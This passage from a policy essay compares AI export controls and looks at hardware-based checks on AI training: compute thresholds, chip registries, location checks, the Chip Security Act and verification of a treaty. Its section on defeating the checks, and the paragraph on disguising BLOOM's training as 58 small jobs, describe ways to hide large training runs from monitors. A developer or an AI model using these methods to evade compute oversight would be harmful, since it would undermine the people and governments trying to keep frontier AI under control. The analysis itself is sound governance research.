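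The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. This is convincing for malicious-code systems, since the draft bans their export to everyone, but less so for large models. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover models already published and that future open releases would get automatic licences. A developer would therefore face a real review before giving the weights to one German bank, but would get a licence automatically to publish them worldwide. A policy aimed mainly at misuse would be stricter about open releases than about single transfers, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after its release. The arrangement makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from particular buyers while Chinese models win users abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November,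 while the ministries were still taking comments.

### Whether these are AI regulation or one tool with two uses

| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter to Anthropic | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AI chips, and weights of the largest closed models | Two named models | 23 AI technologies, including large models and AI chip design |
| Addressee | All exporters | One company | All exporters of the listed technologies |
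| Stated purpose | Keep advanced AI from adversaries and steer where it is built | Keep the models from foreign military intelligence | Protect national security and prevent misuse |
| Procedure | Published rule, with comments afterwards | Private letter, effective at once | Published draft, with comments first and registration at once |
| Use of a model over a network | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

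The letter was the most forceful of the three and was issued with the least process. Even China's draft gave companies a month to comment on a list they could read. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the notice procedure that the emerging-technology power requires, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Five senators wrote in August that unpredictable cut-offs could push customers toward Chinese models. Their letter mentions that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). A share price is weak evidence of lost customers, but ITIF had the same worry about chips.

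The letter was an export control, but it also clearly met Schuett's definition of AI regulation, which requires a binding rule with an AI-specific aim. It took a leading model away from hundreds of millions of people because of what the model could do. The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights also meet the definition, at least as written.

Controls on model weights don't make chip controls AI regulation, since a rule on chips has to qualify by its own object and aim. The AI Diffusion Rule supports counting chip controls better than the letter does, because BIS treated chips and weights as two routes to the same thing and tried to close both. Anyone who accepts that the rule's limit on weights regulated AI needs a reason to say that its chip caps, written to prevent the same outcome, did not. One possible reason is that chips are only an input, but weights are also an input to a running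 system.

Export law was serving two purposes, keeping the model from foreign intelligence services and preventing its misuse by anyone, and in June 2026 these called for different measures. The jailbreak would have worked for any user. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the letter of the law and kept serving Fable 5 to every American, including one who meant to attack a hospital's computers. Export law could address the danger from foreign intelligence services but not from domestic criminals. Anthropic's customers got better safeguards only because the company couldn't sort them by nationality and had to negotiate for permission to switch the model back on.

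The government wanted Anthropic's model on the market once it was satisfied with the repair. The chip controls on China don't let buyers gain access by meeting a similar condition, however careful they are.

Rozenshtein and the five senators both conclude that Congress should write a proper framework for frontier models. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had proposed something similar, in which the government could block a model that outside testers find too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Such a statute could cover misuse within the United States, such as by a criminal in Ohio, without relying on the argument that answering a Canadian's question is an export.

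## Using chips to enforce rules on AI models

A statute on frontier models would need a way to check whether developers obey it. Several laws already use the number of operations in training to define which models they cover, and those operations run on chips that can be counted. If governments check compliance through the chips, rules on chips and rules on models become parts of one system, which is the strongest reason to study them together.

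### Compute thresholds and how to calculate one

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". The revoked Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, as well as the first training run.

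The total for a training run is

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days. Each chip can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, the job achieves 40% of that, and 60 days is about 5.18 × 10⁶ seconds:

20,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (5.18 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵.

The run passes the EU threshold on its fifteenth day. It ends at less than half the American threshold, which would have taken 146 days to reach.

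A regulator can check this total against the model's reported size and training data, using the rule of six operations per weight per token. If the developer reports a model with 400 billion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text, the result is also about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If it reports the same number of weights but only 5 trillion tokens, about 70% of the chips' operations are unexplained.

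Utilisation is the hardest number for an outsider to know. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates must allow for 100% utilisation, which gives 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, and so can't rule out that the model crossed the American threshold.

For now, governments mostly rely on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all did so, and that none of them has set up an independent technical way to confirm those figures. Ansari's paper rates 20 ways of using hardware to check or enforce AI rules, and takes the more cautious rating where its sources disagree. The table lists eight of them, roughly in order of how much they require of the hardware.

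| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre usage records | Show who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | Confirm that declared chips are on site | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Follow each chip from factory to scrap | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations it performs | Needs research |
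| Proof of training | Show how a developer trained a particular model | Needs research |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip whose licence has run out | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Let a training run start only if several governments sign | Speculative |

### Registries and reports from data centres

A chip registry would work much like a register of cars. The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier, and each owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips finer than 14 nanometres, so a registry could start with nearly complete figures for new chips.

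Regulators need usage records to find out who has trained a large model, because a registry shows only who could. Cloud companies already keep such records for billing, and they know how many chips a customer used, for how long, how the chips were linked and how much power they drew. Executive Order 14110 made use of some of this information by requiring reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

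Another proposal would have cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The 60-day run above uses 28.8 million H100-hours, so it would trigger a warning set at 25% but not one set at 50%.

Software can help to distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody in those tests was trying to fool them. A developer could also hide training by dividing it among several cloud companies. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, calculated that the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have been disguised as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. A government would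 have to combine the companies' records to see the total. A developer that owns its chips wouldn't appear in those records, so it would have to report its own use or admit inspectors.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A registry also depends on owners telling the truth about where their chips are. Location verification checks their claims by timing how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

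Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor in Malaysia, just across the water from Singapore. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's signed reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply down, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the chip look nearer without extracting the key and using it on a device in Johor.

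Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to check chips' locations, for under $1 million over several years. The H100 already has a secure area that could support these checks. But they would not show what a chip computes, and a chip that is legally in Johor but used by a barred tenant would pass every check.

Congress may soon require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman first signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. By 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts,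 according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. It has passed one every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), so the act's chances look good. But chip measures can still be removed late. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's backing, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill.

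Representative Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of the Chip Security Act, offered a version of it in June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). That text gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. A timed location check would qualify, as would periodic on-site audits or regular statements from an American-headquartered company that it still controls all its chips, so the rule wouldn't have to put a tracker on every chip. Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch or hardware changes, and it doesn't cover chips inside the United States. Negotiators may have changed these details since June.

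The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company expecting a "periodic" audit can move incriminating chips before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. Rehman also criticizes the first version of the bill for giving Commerce 180 days instead of a year, and wants the record of chips to be compulsory because treaty inspectors could use it later. Rehman has no legal training, but the June amendment keeps the audit wording, the 180-day deadline and the optional record.

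Nvidia and its trade association have reportedly disagreed about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and says that prototypes already run on H100s.

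Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, so the basic technique appears feasible. The industry may still be right that nobody has tried these checks on millions of chips in every kind of network. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has been building a service that lets data-centre operators monitor the health and inventory of their chips, starting with the Blackwell series. Operators have to switch the service on, which smugglers have no reason to do.

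### Chips that run only permitted work

The most demanding proposals would build the rule into the chip. The cheapest approach would use the H100's existing counters, which track its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. A government could ask for the readings. But the counters were designed for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them, so the readings would be reliable only if the company cooperated.

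Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and disables part of the chip when the allowance runs out. The owner then needs a new licence with a digital signature that the block can check. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add less than 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors.

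A regulator could keep a group of 10,000 chips from doing more than 10²⁵ operations by licensing each chip for 10²¹, about a month's work at 40% utilisation. But a month of answering customers' questions would use up the allowance just as a month of training would.

A design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) could enforce more specific rules. It adds a second processor that monitors everything passing in and out of the AI chip, inside a case that wipes its secrets if anyone breaks in. This processor could, for example, record how much computing went into a model and which data the developer used, or block the chip from joining an unapproved group of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

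Ansari is more cautious. Nobody knows how much the second processor would slow the AI chip down, and FlexHEG's designers say early versions may have to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that metering on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work started at the beginning of 2027, metering would be widespread enough some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

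### Verifying a treaty

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Barnett does, and ask how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI. Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁶ operations. On their approach, verification would go roughly like this:

1. The two governments agree which chips count as AI chips. The American export rules already draw such a line.
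2. Each government declares its chips. Inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras, and new chips join the count when they leave the factory.
3. Inspectors set aside sites that are too small to matter.
4. The remaining data centres keep logs of what their chips do, and inspectors test samples of the logs.
5. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that nobody has verified. If these are too few for a forbidden run, the country has kept its word.

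The last step gets harder as the number of chips grows. A country with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run takes about 70 million, so inspectors have to account for at least 92% of the hours to rule one out. With a million H100s, roughly the computing power Chinese companies held at the end of 2025, they have to account for more than 99.2%.

Inspectors can test a log by repeating part of the training it records. During training, the data centre saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records the text used between them. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies, train the earlier one on the recorded text and check whether the result matches the later one. Neither country would want to hand over its weights for this, so the test would have to run in a data centre that both trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

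They also suggest a method that doesn't require seeing any code. Inspectors would allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve users, because text takes only a few bytes per token. But training across many groups requires exchanging updates to the whole model, which come to 400 gigabytes for 200 billion weights at two bytes each. Over a connection of 1 gigabyte per second, each exchange would take nearly seven minutes, and ordinary training needs one every few seconds.

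Newer training methods make this less secure. The INTELLECT-1 project had its scattered machines exchange results only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a seven-minute wait would take up about 15% of the training time. Developers have used such methods across continents for models of up to 10 billion weights, but nobody has shown that the methods can match the best conventional training. If they can, inspectors will also have to watch the small sites set aside in step 3, since groups of 5,000 chips could then combine for a large run.

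Inspections, cameras and interviews with staff could begin at once, but most other techniques need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology, so a country that opened every data centre to inspectors could do without special chips. They assume strong political will from the outset, but whether either government would accept such access is a political question.

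A state laboratory can open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical. Ansari therefore proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which the hardware need not be unbreakable but tampering must leave traces that somebody can find later. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing is a greater danger, because it would reach every chip in a production run. China has more to fear from this than the United States does, since American companies design most of the chips.

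### What could defeat the checks

Repeatedly lowering the limit on training compute to offset better algorithms makes verification harder. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors of a million H100s would have to account for more than 99.9% of the chip-hours. A lower limit would also cover more universities and ordinary businesses.

Developers can get around a threshold even without better algorithms. A developer can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that falls below the threshold. A treaty that accounts for all large training runs would cover the teacher, but a law that covers only released models might not. Neither would cover a developer that improves a published model with a little more training or by running it longer on each question.

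The chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s, are another gap because they have none of this new hardware. Inspectors can count the ones they find, and a software update could add location checks to some, but nobody holding smuggled chips will install it. Existing chips will matter less as faster ones outnumber them, although better algorithms let their owners do more with them.

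Monitoring also exposes information that companies and governments want to keep private. Usage records can reveal a developer's research plans, and a corrupt government could abuse a chip registry. Secure hardware might prove that a run stayed under a limit without revealing the model, but Ansari points out that researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's secure processors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could target the mechanism in the Senate's version of the Chip Security Act. Chipmakers sell the same chips to American agencies and companies, so an attacker who found a flaw might be able to locate those chips or disable them. The House amendment leaves out kill switches, which reduces the risk that attackers will disable chips more than the risk that they will locate them.

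Engineering can't answer the objection about trust. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Chip Security Act "is about winning the AI Arms Race" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies there are any. In July, Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). If Chinese officials first encounter location checks as an American method of catching smugglers, they will probably be slower to accept the same checks as a neutral part of a treaty.

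The June amendment makes this worse by exempting chips in the United States, which China would want to count before believing that American developers were keeping to a limit. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the countries they visit and can't switch off a reactor from abroad. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring approval for a licence from all or most of a group of governments, so that no single country could shut down another's chips. Nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

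### What needs export controls and what needs only tracking

Enforcing a domestic law on models mostly requires tracking how chips are used. A German regulator, for example, could check a developer's reported computing total against the records of a data centre in Frankfurt without denying anyone chips. A treaty's declarations and inspections also depend on the consent of the countries involved.

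Export law is useful when chips go to a country that hasn't agreed to any checks. The Chip Security Act would make checks a condition of sale, so a buyer in Malaysia, for example, could get the chips only with an audit, an attestation or a location signal. This could even increase exports, because under the June amendment Commerce would consider whether chips with such mechanisms should get more flexible treatment. That flexibility makes sense if the main worry about a buyer is that the chips will disappear.

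Refusing outright to sell chips has a narrower role. It could punish a treaty member that cheats, or keep large numbers of chips from a country that stays outside the treaty, as in Belfield's proposal. Controls on chipmaking machines help keep the number of chip factories small enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart add that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must cooperate for a treaty to work. They also suggest that strict export controls and well-guarded model weights could make a treaty unnecessary for a while, because the United States could then govern frontier AI through domestic law alone. That no longer looks realistic, because the best public Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

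The licence conditions for H200s already give BIS some of the information a regulator of AI models would need, such as the names of expected remote users. BIS uses this information to decide who may have the chips, but has no federal limit on training to enforce with it.
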